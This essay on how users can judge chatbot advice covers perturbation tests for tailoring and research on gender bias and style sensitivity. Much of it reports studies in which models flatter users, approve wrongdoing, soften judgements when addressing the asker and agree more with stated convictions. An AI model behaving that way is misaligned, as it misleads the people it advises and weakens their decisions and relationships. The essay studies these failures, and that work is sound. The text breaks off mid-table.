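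Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice reasons from the expert's performance to the expert's knowledge, and from there to the conclusion. He warns that this reasoning is delicate, because quick, smooth answers may come from knowledge, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for demeanour itself. Companies that use people's preferences between replies to train chatbots have created something like that market.

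Performance is only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. The others help the accountant less than they might help someone choosing a surgeon:

- Other experts may agree. But Goldman notes that a guru's devoted followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, and chatbots that learned from similar text may agree for a similar reason.
- Third parties may have assessed the expert. Some tests of AI advice, though, give credit for asking questions, so they can reward the same performance.
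- The expert may have interests in the matter. She can ask what the company gains if she likes the answer, but that doesn't tell her whether this answer is wrong.
- The expert may have a track record. Nobody has one for decisions like hers, because nobody sees how the other choice would have gone.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up on Goldman's problem. It grants that novices do badly when they try to settle the question themselves, because training gives the experts a large advantage. The accountant cannot easily check a claim about how often small software companies fail, but she knows more than any assistant about her partner, her sister and her evenings. So, unlike Goldman's novice, she can directly check the part of the argument that concerns her own life.

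### Signs that cost more to fake

Some signs of good advice are harder to fake than a question or a list of three options. Suppose the assistant writes, "Could your partner find work there? If not, I'd lean towards declining, because you said you would hate to live apart." To write this, a model has to work out what the decision depends on, which is a large part of giving good advice. The reply also commits the assistant to a position, so if the user answers no and it recommends accepting anyway, she can see the contradiction.

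Suppose 40% of good replies include a question like this and explain why they ask it, but only 8% of bad replies do. If half of all replies are good, seeing such a question raises the chance that the advice is good from 50% to 83%. Not seeing one lowers it only to 39%, because most good replies don't include one either.

The reason is more informative if the assistant gives it before she answers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 connected facts about people's lives to arguments about the companies, to support rankings that had nothing to do with those people. A language model can easily produce a plausible reason for a conclusion it has already reached. If it states the reason in advance, the person's answer may go against the conclusion.

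A well-chosen question can still come from a checklist. Many people ask about job offers in other cities, so a model can learn that partners, schools and housing usually matter, and its questions will seem to fit the accountant's case. A question that picks up an unusual detail is stronger evidence that the assistant is responding to her circumstances. For example, if she mentions in passing that the hospital has stopped replacing people who leave, and the assistant asks whether her own job is safe, that question is less likely to come from a standard list about relocation. She could also change such a detail and see whether the recommendation changes.

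## How can a user test whether advice is really tailored?

A user can test whether advice is tailored by asking the same question again with one detail changed. The recommendation should change if the detail matters to the decision and stay the same if it doesn't. Chatbots sometimes answer an identical question differently, so the user needs to run each version several times. Researchers who ran such tests on thousands of requests found that recent models recommend lower salaries to women than to men with the same record. They also found that changing one answer can move a quarter or more of a client's savings into or out of stocks.

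The test suits a question like the accountant's because nobody needs to know the right answer. Her aims are the same in every run, so the test can also show cause and effect, which chat logs cannot.

### Running the test

1. Write the question out in full, with the facts and values that bear on it, and save it so that every run uses the same words.
2. Turn off the assistant's memory and start a new conversation for each run.
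3. End the message with a request for a one-line verdict: accept, decline or can't say.
4. Copy the message and change one detail. Before running it, write down which way the verdict should move, if at all.
5. Run each version five times.
6. Record the verdicts before reading the reasoning.

Testing each version in a new conversation matters because an earlier answer can influence a later one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided on a request after seeing nearly identical past requests and the decisions made on them. The new decisions shifted towards the past ones, even though the instructions told the models to decide from the facts of the current request. If the accountant tests her second version in the same conversation, the assistant's first recommendation may have a similar effect.

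The user should record a reply's recommendation separately from the rest of the text, because a reply can repeat her details without using them. Judging a long reply by an overall impression also adds noise. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) ran the same request through a model five times and used a model to convert the written advice into numbers. Most of the variation came from the model writing new advice each time, but some came from the conversion.

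The "can't say" option is useful because advice can shift without reversing. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same odds framed as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of matched question groups, but switches between yes and no were rare.

Asking for a verdict pushes the assistant to recommend something, so this test cannot show whether the assistant would normally ask questions or leave the decision to the user. If the assistant asks a question anyway, she can add the answer to both versions and start again.

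### Which details to change

Suppose the accountant writes in her full message that her partner can find work in the new city, that they would hate to live apart, and that she would give up two evenings a week for the 20% rise. She adds that three in ten companies like this one fail within a year, and that she is leaning towards accepting. The assistant mostly recommends accepting.

| Change to the message | Should the verdict move? | What a failure means |
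| --- | --- | --- |
| Her partner has looked for work there and found none (a decision-changing fact) | Yes, towards declining | The assistant may mention her partner but gives his prospects little weight |
| She would not give up the evenings for the rise (a different value) | Yes, towards declining | The advice does not depend on what she cares about |
| She drives a different make of car (an irrelevant detail) | No | Something unrelated to the job affects the advice |
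| She signs with a man's name | No | The assistant is guessing her priorities from her gender |
| "Seven in ten survive the year" replaces "three in ten fail" | No | The wording of the odds affects the advice |
| She leans towards staying, with the same facts and values | Hardly | The assistant is agreeing with her |

The UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots are far more likely to agree with users who state their opinion first, according to TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask, but how you ask*. Her leaning tells the assistant a little about what she wants, so a small shift in the last row could be reasonable. A complete reversal would be hard to defend, because she has already stated the facts and her values.

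The first two changes were chosen as reasons to decline because the assistant initially recommends accepting. Adding that the hospital plans to cut her post would be a poor test, since it could only give the assistant another reason to recommend accepting. To test whether that fact affects the advice, she would need to add it to a version of the message that leads the assistant to recommend declining.

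Changing one detail at a time can also miss facts that matter only together. In the earlier example, accepting was a mistake only if her partner could not find work and her savings were also short. An assistant that took this into account correctly would give the same advice when she changed either fact alone, and she might wrongly conclude that it was ignoring both. If she suspects that two facts interact, she should also try changing both at once.

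### How much of a change is luck?

Suppose the assistant says "accept" in 4 of 5 runs before a change and in 0 of 5 after it. If the change made no difference, the four "accept" verdicts could have fallen anywhere among the ten runs. There are 210 ways to choose four runs from ten, and only 5 of them put all four before the change. A split this strongly in favour of the first group would therefore arise by chance 5 times in 210, or about 2% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided exact test.

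Suppose the assistant says "accept" in 4 of 5 runs before and 3 of 5 after. The seven "accept" answers can fall among the ten runs in 120 ways, and 60 of those put at least four in the first group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large half the time, so the result doesn't show that the advice changed.

| "Accept" before the change | "Accept" after the change | Probability of a fall this large by chance |
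| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |

These figures apply when she has said beforehand that the verdict should fall. With an irrelevant detail, she would count a move in either direction, so the 2.4% becomes 4.8%. If she tests many details, one will probably produce a large gap by luck, so she should rerun any surprising result before believing it.

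Five runs of each version are usually enough to detect a near-complete reversal but not a moderate shift. If a change lowers the assistant's true acceptance rate from 95% to 5%, there is about a nine in ten chance that the runs will show a gap large enough to occur less than 5% of the time if the change had no effect. If the rate falls from 80% to 40%, the chance of seeing such a gap is only about one in seven. Failing to find one therefore doesn't prove that the assistant ignored the detail.

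Assistants can give different advice when asked the same question twice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated every request. The model recommended the same party both times in 85% of cases. A user who asked once before and once after changing a detail in the prompt would see a different recommendation 15% of the time even if the change had no effect. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about health care to 19 model configurations ten times each. The typical model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

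### Audits of details that should not matter

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran the closest large-scale version of the accountant's test. They asked models for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing signs of the candidate's gender while keeping qualifications, experience and occupation the same. Their main study indicated gender only through first names and pronouns, and covered 80,000 requests split equally between models from four companies.

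All four models recommended higher salary targets for men, with gaps from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for, and the rankings of 24 differed significantly by gender. Remote work and parental leave ranked higher for women. Stock options, relocation assistance and salary increases ranked higher for men, even though a candidate's name doesn't affect whether they need help moving to another city.

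The models had no information about anyone's family or preferences. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. This is their reply to the argument that the models made a sensible guess, since women may on average care more about flexible hours. An adviser can avoid guessing by asking. The study did not test whether the gap would shrink if the candidate stated her priorities, as the accountant does in her full message.

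A single user would have little chance of finding this bias by herself. The salary gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, a measure of how much the recommendations varied. If her own runs varied as much, she would need about 50 runs of each version to detect the largest gap reliably and about 800 to detect the smallest. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare its offers to men and women, but a candidate never sees the advice given to a man with her record.

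Medical audits have found that writing style also affects AI advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that did not change the medical content, such as adding typos, extra spaces, hesitant wording or dramatic wording. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home. On average, the changes shifted this recommendation by about 7 to 9%, and dramatic wording shifted it by about 13%. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

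These were older models, and a small language model did some of the rewriting, so the meaning may occasionally have changed along with the style. The result is more worrying because people given similar cases were less affected by such changes. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues found that 36 medical students changed their treatment choices less than the models did when only gender or style changed. But the students agreed with one another less often than the models did, and AI-written summaries of a case changed the students' choices more than the models'.

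Irrelevant details can also make a model's answers worse. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025), adding a stray remark to an exam question, such as one about an unrelated health condition, cut models' accuracy by up to 17.9%. So the row about her car is a real test, though a remark that sounds relevant would be a harder one.

Audits, like users, need to check how much answers vary when the question stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to 150 medical exam questions and compared six models' answers with their answers to the originals. It found that 20.3% of answers changed. But it compared only one reply to each version, so some answers would probably have changed without the descriptions. The added age could also clash with the case, for example when the patient was a newborn.

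### Do models respond to the facts that should matter?

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether AI models consider the whole person. They invented 1,000 investment clients aged 25 to 75, with savings from nothing to over $8 million and up to five dependants, and had GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family build a portfolio for each. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict each recommendation from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

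The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in predicting how much GPT-4o put into stocks, and 55% for GPT-5.4. Income carried very little. The newer models' choices reflected a wider range of client details, but requiring these models to search the web made their portfolios more alike from one client to the next.

Risk tolerance may deserve a lot of weight in a decision about stocks, and Ross and Lo do not claim to know the correct portfolio for anyone. They argue that suitable advice must also reflect how much risk a client can afford, so no single answer should almost entirely determine it. They add that checking individual replies would miss the problem, because each portfolio looks reasonable by itself. The accountant should therefore test some less prominent facts as well as the most prominent one, since an assistant that responds to her salary may still ignore her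 savings.

Models can also respond too strongly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. In 2009, 41% gave a different answer. The researchers gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 800 of these households, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept all other details the same.

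When a household's answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the changed answer caused nearly all of the shift. These models would easily pass a test of whether they respond to values. But people often answer such questions differently for reasons that have little to do with what they want, and some of these households would have received very different portfolios on different days. Some people had probably changed their minds, though, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the surveys.

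Bakshi and colleagues tested two ways for an adviser to handle a client's uncertain answer about their values. Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made their advice steadier, but it also led them to recommend 22% stocks, instead of 4%, to people who had said they would take no risk at all. Asking the client worked better. When a client's answer differed from their earlier one, the models saw an exchange in which the adviser asked about the difference and the client said they had picked the wrong statement. This cut the unwanted movement in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully when the client confirmed a real change. However, the clients' replies were scripted and perfectly clear, and real replies often aren't clear.

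The accountant can try something similar herself. If the recommendation reverses when she changes what she says about how she feels about her evenings, she has learned that the decision depends on a preference she may not be sure of, and she should think more about that preference before Friday.

### When the user does not know what to change

The test works only on details that the user thinks of. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain won't test whether the word "sudden" changes the advice. Users can partly fix this by asking the assistant what would change its recommendation, then making that change in a new conversation. The accountant might learn that the assistant's recommendation depends on how much money the company has left, which she had not thought to mention.

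A user shouldn't take the assistant's word for which details would change its advice. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 given their age and education. The models then had to change the details to flip their own prediction, and the researchers checked the result in a fresh conversation. On the income task, 97% of the changes worked, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When the instructions asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the changes flipped the prediction.

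Neither kind of answer would help the accountant. An assistant may be right that it would recommend declining if the company were bankrupt, but she learns nothing useful from that. Another may say it would change its recommendation if she had less than six months' savings, then still recommend accepting when she says she has three.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were better at suggesting edits that would change their own answers. Each doubling of a model's size raised the share of edits that worked by about 12 percentage points. Telling models to identify their reasons first made the edits look more sensible to people but no more likely to work. The tasks involved film reviews and pairs of sentences, and the models came from two older families, so today's assistants may do better.

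Similar problems appear when models tell people what to do. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had 13 models explain why a request had been denied. When the researchers made exactly the changes the models suggested, the advice worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models had to make a small, realistic change to a medical case so that a different answer became correct, and only 25.3% of attempts succeeded. One model changed the patient from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer.

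The accountant can use the assistant's suggestions as a list of details to test. If the assistant names a fact that makes no difference in five new conversations, she has good reason to doubt its explanation. The list will still leave out anything the assistant never considered.

### Responding to a fact is not the same as being right

An assistant can pass every row of the table and still give bad advice. Suppose it recommends declining whenever a partner has no job lined up. Its advice would change in the right direction for the accountant, who would hate to live apart, but it would also tell a couple who wouldn't mind living apart to turn down a good job. An assistant might also respond sensibly to everything she says while wrongly believing that software companies hardly ever fail. The test can show that the advice depends on her circumstances and values, but she still has to check the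 facts and the reasoning.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the assistant still advises her to accept in every run after she says that her partner has found nothing and that she would be miserable alone, it is either ignoring this or has a strong reason to set it aside. She can ask which, and check whether the reason would apply to anyone with a job offer.

Running the original message and the six changes in the table five times each takes 35 conversations, which few people will do. A shorter test changes only the decision-changing fact and runs each message three times. That takes six conversations, which is feasible before Friday. If the assistant says "accept" in all three runs of the original message and in none of the changed one, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 20.

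Companies and regulators could test far more cheaply than users can. Bakshi and colleagues sent 47,264 requests for about $98, a fifth of a cent each, and they argue that companies should run such audits on their own advisers. Testing at that scale could also find the differences between men and women that Born and colleagues measured, which are too small to show up in a handful of runs. It would not show whether an assistant had considered the accountant's partner, so the six conversations may still be worth her time for a decision as large as moving city.

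## Does asking about values lead to advice that merely agrees with the user?

It can, because models tend to agree with the people they advise, and a question about values gives them something new to agree with. If the accountant says she wants adventure, the assistant can tell her that the new job is an adventure. Her values should affect the recommendation, but not what the assistant tells her about the facts, such as how likely the company is to survive.

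### Why models learn to agree

Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, so if people tend to prefer replies that take their side, a model can learn to do that. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found early signs of this. On questions with no correct answer, Google's PaLM models followed the user's opinion more often when they were larger and when they had been trained to follow instructions.

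But people's preference for agreement may be weaker than this explanation assumes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had said something true.

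The exceptions matter for advice. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' replies, the gap was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. In a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

Developers also use AI models as judges, which can be another source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A small model trained on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. The effect is small, and the researchers had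 picked 20 qualities likely to produce it. Randomly chosen qualities sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

Still, that wording is very close to the claim that a good adviser leaves the decision with the person. A developer who rewards an assistant for respecting people's choices may also be rewarding it for endorsing them. Respect and endorsement are especially hard to tell apart when the user is talking about values. An assistant can correct the accountant if she says that seven in ten such companies fail, but if she says that adventure matters most to her, there is nothing to correct, so agreeing with her looks the same as respecting her.

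### Eleven models compared with human judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, on three sets of messages. For each set, they left out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly withheld approval, and calculated the share of the rest that approved.

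| Messages | Number | People who approved | Models' replies that approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts whose writer the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

The "48% more" seems to mean 48 percentage points more, because the paper's charts label each model with its difference from the human figure. That would put the models at about 87%.

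The second row has a zero because the researchers kept only posts where the community had ruled against the writer. Reddit's voters may also have unusual standards, though the result held up when the researchers used paid online raters instead. Even so, the models sided with the writer in about half of the disputes where the community had not.

The models often judge a person's actions more harshly when they are not addressing that person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had models assess Reddit disputes independently and then reply to the people who wrote about them. Models that had judged an action wrong often left that judgement out of the reply or took no position. So an assistant may be kinder to the accountant's plan when replying to her than when assessing it independently.

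### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from Reddit in which the community had ruled against them, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to approve or disapprove.

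| Approving AI compared with disapproving AI | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How far people thought they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| How willing they were to apologise or put things right | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after talking to the disapproving AI, and 50% after the approving one. Neither a warmer, more human style nor telling people that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to these judgements. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

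The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of each gap came from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. In the real conflicts, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The results for imagined disputes are easier to interpret, but they concern what people said they would do in somebody else's quarrel.

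The researchers say the condition is missing because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. An assistant that asks about values and then withholds its opinion may have the same problem. If the accountant describes her plan and the assistant replies only with questions, she may think it agrees.

### Do people want an assistant that agrees?

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the approving AI more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", and someone who believes this has little reason to look for a second opinion.

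Two other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people use AI assistants with different personas on everyday tasks. The "objective" persona was more accurate when users pushed back, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated an ordinary assistant about the same as the sycophantic ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people liked a chatbot slightly less when it was more sycophantic than the ordinary version.

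*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that ordinary assistants may already agree with people about as much as people like, which would make these results consistent with each other. If so, a company that watches its ratings would have no reason to make its assistant more flattering, but it would lose approval by making the assistant much franker.

### Stating an opinion and asking a question

The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much a model's agreement depends on how people phrase things (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, *Ask Don't Tell*, 2026). The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of opinion, for and against. They sent the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery, excessive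 agreement and avoiding disagreement.

Replies to statements scored markedly higher for sycophancy than replies to questions, which scored near zero. Statements beginning "I am convinced that" drew the most sycophancy, followed by those beginning "I believe that" and then claims with neither phrase. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The gap between questions and statements was 24 percentage points on the scoring scale. That is a difference in scores, not in the share of replies that agreed, and the typical reply scored only 1 out of 15. Part of the gap arises because a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The differences among the statements are better evidence because the statements express the same opinions with more or less conviction.

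The study did not cover answers to an assistant's own questions. But when an assistant asks users what matters most to them, the natural answer is a first-person statement of conviction, such as "Loyalty matters most to me", which is the form that drew the most agreement in the study.

Sounding unsure may not help either. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) compared different ways of seeking agreement across 106 models and found that tentative requests got more accommodating answers than confident ones. Dubois and colleagues varied how firmly people stated an opinion, while this test varied the small words people add when they ask for one, such as "right?" and "maybe?", which may be why the results seem to conflict. Both suggest that the assistant responds to how people phrase things as well as to their situation. The 2026 paper also reports that people with real dilemmas often do write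 tentatively.

### Memory and long conversations

An assistant that remembers people's values may agree with them more. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then asked five models about ten disputes in which Reddit users had ruled against the person who posted. The models answered with no background, with a student's conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person who posted had done something wrong.

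| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with two weeks of conversations | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

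The profile came with instructions to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think these may have mattered more than the profile itself. Their other test, which is closer to the question of values, had students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Some explanations were generated using the students' conversations and others without them. The conversations brought the explanations closer to the students' views only when the model could infer the student's politics. An assistant that has asked about someone's values would not need to infer them.

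Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. They counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning replies that endorsed something the model should have corrected or questioned. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile made little difference.

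A long personal conversation also raised the rate by about 2 points, even when it was another person's. An equally long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate slightly, so length alone does not explain the increase. The profile had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the message.

One experiment, by Litvak and Leqi, points the other way. Giving models personal facts reduced sycophancy in all five models, from 7–20% of replies to 1–7%. But sycophancy there meant backing someone's plan without raising critical missing information. A fact such as chest pain is a reason to object to a training plan, while a description of someone's outlook is mostly a reason to approve. If that explains why this result differs, asking about circumstances should make advice less flattering, and asking about values carries more of the risk.

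### What a person's values may change

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not count agreement as sycophancy when the user's claim is valid or their preference is genuine. The same distinction should apply to advice. A person's values may change which option the adviser recommends, but they should not change what the adviser says about the facts, the odds, or other people's interests, or whether the adviser mentions an unwelcome option.

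Suppose a sales manager works for a family furniture firm that has lost its largest customer and paid last month's wages late. He tells an assistant that loyalty matters most to him and asks whether he should stay.

His loyalty can properly change the answer. Suppose staying is worth +8 points to him if the firm survives and −6 if it fails, and leaving now is worth 0. Staying is then better only if the firm's chance of surviving is above 43%. Now suppose he would also value having stood by the owner at 3 points, whatever happens to the firm. Staying is then better at any chance above 21%. If the real chance is 30%, a good adviser should suggest that most people in his position leave, but that he stay.

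A sycophantic assistant might also recommend staying, but on the grounds that firms like this usually pull through and that his has a 60% chance. His loyalty can justify staying at lower odds, but it doesn't change the odds themselves. He would be worse off for hearing the recommendation justified this way, because he would see less need to save and, if the odds got worse, might not notice when they became too low for even him to stay.

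The other limits apply as follows:

- **Facts.** Late wages are a warning sign however fond he is of the owner. The adviser should be just as ready to mention facts that favour staying, such as redundancy pay that he might lose by resigning first.
- **Other people.** His children depend on his income. How much weight to give them is partly a question of values, so the adviser can leave the weighing to him, but should not leave them out.
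- **Unwelcome options.** He may not want to hear that he could look for another job while he stays. It costs him little, and he can't consider it if nobody brings it up.

Statements about values often contain factual claims. A user who says "I can't leave, because they would collapse without me" may be expressing loyalty, but he is also making a prediction, which may be wrong. The adviser can also ask whom he is loyal to. If he is more loyal to his colleagues than to the owner, he might help them more by finding a job at a stable company and telling them about vacancies there.

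He can check whether the assistant keeps values and facts separate by resending the message with "security" in place of "loyalty". The recommendation may well change, but the estimate of the firm's chances should stay the same.

### Values that the question helps to create

People partly form their preferences when somebody asks about them, whereas the sales manager has so far had a settled value that the assistant either respects or exploits. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. Many people chose the safer gamble and then put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, and pricing to the size of the prize, so neither answer was simply the true preference.

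John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that asking people what they value often helps to create a preference instead of uncovering one they already had, and that the questioner can do this well or badly.

An assistant might ask the sales manager how much loyalty matters to him. Few people would say it matters little, so he says it matters a lot, and the assistant advises him to stay because loyalty matters to him. If the assistant had asked how much his family's security mattered, he could have answered just as sincerely and been advised to leave. Counsellors' questions can steer people in the same way. The effect is hard to notice in the assistant's case because it justifies its advice in the manager's own words, so the advice seems to come from him.

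People don't always say they value what an adviser suggests. In a study by Bond and colleagues, business students gave low ratings to an aim that none of them had thought of. The wording of a question matters most when someone sincerely holds several values and hasn't decided between them, which is often why they are asking for advice.

### How to ask without inviting agreement

One remedy is to ask about values before hearing which way the person leans. People tend to open with their leaning, so an assistant rarely gets the chance, but it can do something similar. Dubois and colleagues had one model rewrite a statement of opinion as a question and a separate model answer the question, so the second model did not receive the opinion. This reduced sycophancy more than any other method they tried. Having a single model rewrite the statement before answering was less effective, but still worked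 better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Plain instructions seem to be an unreliable way to prevent sycophancy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models considered cases in which the user was one of two parties. Telling them not to be sycophantic barely affected one small model and biased GPT-4.1 against the user. An assistant that habitually opposes people is no better an adviser than one that always agrees. Asking the models what they would say if they didn't know which party was the user did not remove the bias either.

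For personal advice, the rewritten question has to keep the person's facts and values and remove only the signs of which answer they favor. An example is "He puts loyalty first, has two children and two months' savings, and his employer has paid wages late. Should he stay?" Dubois and colleagues did not test messages this detailed, and they warn that rewriting could subtly change what someone meant.

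Users can also do this themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a plain summary of the study, advises people to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. The sales manager could give his circumstances and values, ask whether to stay, and wait until the assistant has given its view before mentioning that he is inclined to stay.

Once the person has named a value, it also helps to ask what counts against it. If he says loyalty, the assistant can ask what would make him regret having stayed, or how many months of late wages he would accept. It can also ask who else the decision affects, since replies that approve of the user's choice tend to leave those people out. Better still, it can start by asking what he would miss if he left and what he would be relieved to get away from, without naming any value. The order of those two questions still matters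 a little, but he supplies both sides himself.

The assistant can also summarize the user's values and let him correct the summary before using it to give advice. The summary has to be specific enough for him to reject. "You care about loyalty, but you also need security" fits almost anyone, and he will probably accept it as readily as Forer's students accepted their identical personality sketches. If the assistant instead said "You would go two months without pay for the owner's sake, but you wouldn't borrow against the house," he would know at once if it was wrong.

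An assistant with a memory should let users correct what it stores. A user who says "loyalty matters most" may be talking only about one employer during a bad month. If the assistant saves that as a general fact about him, it could cite it a year later as a reason to stay with a business partner who is cheating him.

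## Do users want to be asked questions?

People generally like an assistant to ask a few relevant questions before it advises them, and dislike vague or irrelevant ones. In a Google study, people rated a health assistant that asked questions above ordinary Gemini on five of six scales, though they were no more eager to use it next time. But in a 2026 experiment, answering two questions first led people to check the advice less and accept more of its mistakes.

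### The case against asking

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants an answer, and every question delays it. Some questions are about things the person has already said. A long series of questions feels like an interrogation, and the most useful ones are often about private matters such as money, health or marriage. The accountant, typing on her phone at lunch with a deadline on Friday, might well give up on an assistant that asks about her savings, her partner and her attitude to risk before it mentions the job. Raters who see only the first reply may prefer a direct answer for similar reasons.

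Part of this is a complaint about bad questions, which developers could improve. The rest applies even to good questions, because answering them takes time and means telling a company something private.

### Google's health assistant

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether people think an AI's questions are worth the wait. The team first interviewed 33 people in three rounds while they tried out prototypes on their own health questions.

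In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms used two versions. One listed possible causes immediately, with its questions underneath. The other asked questions for four to ten turns before giving any answer. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first, and one compared it to talking to a doctor.

The second round covered a wider range of health questions, and the results were less clear. Six people preferred the assistant that asked questions and three preferred ordinary Gemini. Those three mostly thought their question didn't need narrowing down. Only one person in ten directly answered any of the assistant's questions. The assistant's replies were long, and its questions sometimes came at the end and sometimes in the middle, so people missed them or thought they were rhetorical.

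In the final study, 130 American adults used two assistants for at least three minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash as Google released it, and the other was the same model after Google had trained it to ask questions. The version trained to ask questions did so in 96% of its first replies, compared with 10% for the released version.

| | Each assistant rated separately | The two compared directly |
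| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Relevance of its questions | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Tailoring to the person's situation | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Understanding the person's goal | Asking assistant higher | Asking assistant preferred |
| Efficiency | Asking assistant higher | No clear preference |
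| Ease of use | No significant difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not rated | No clear preference |

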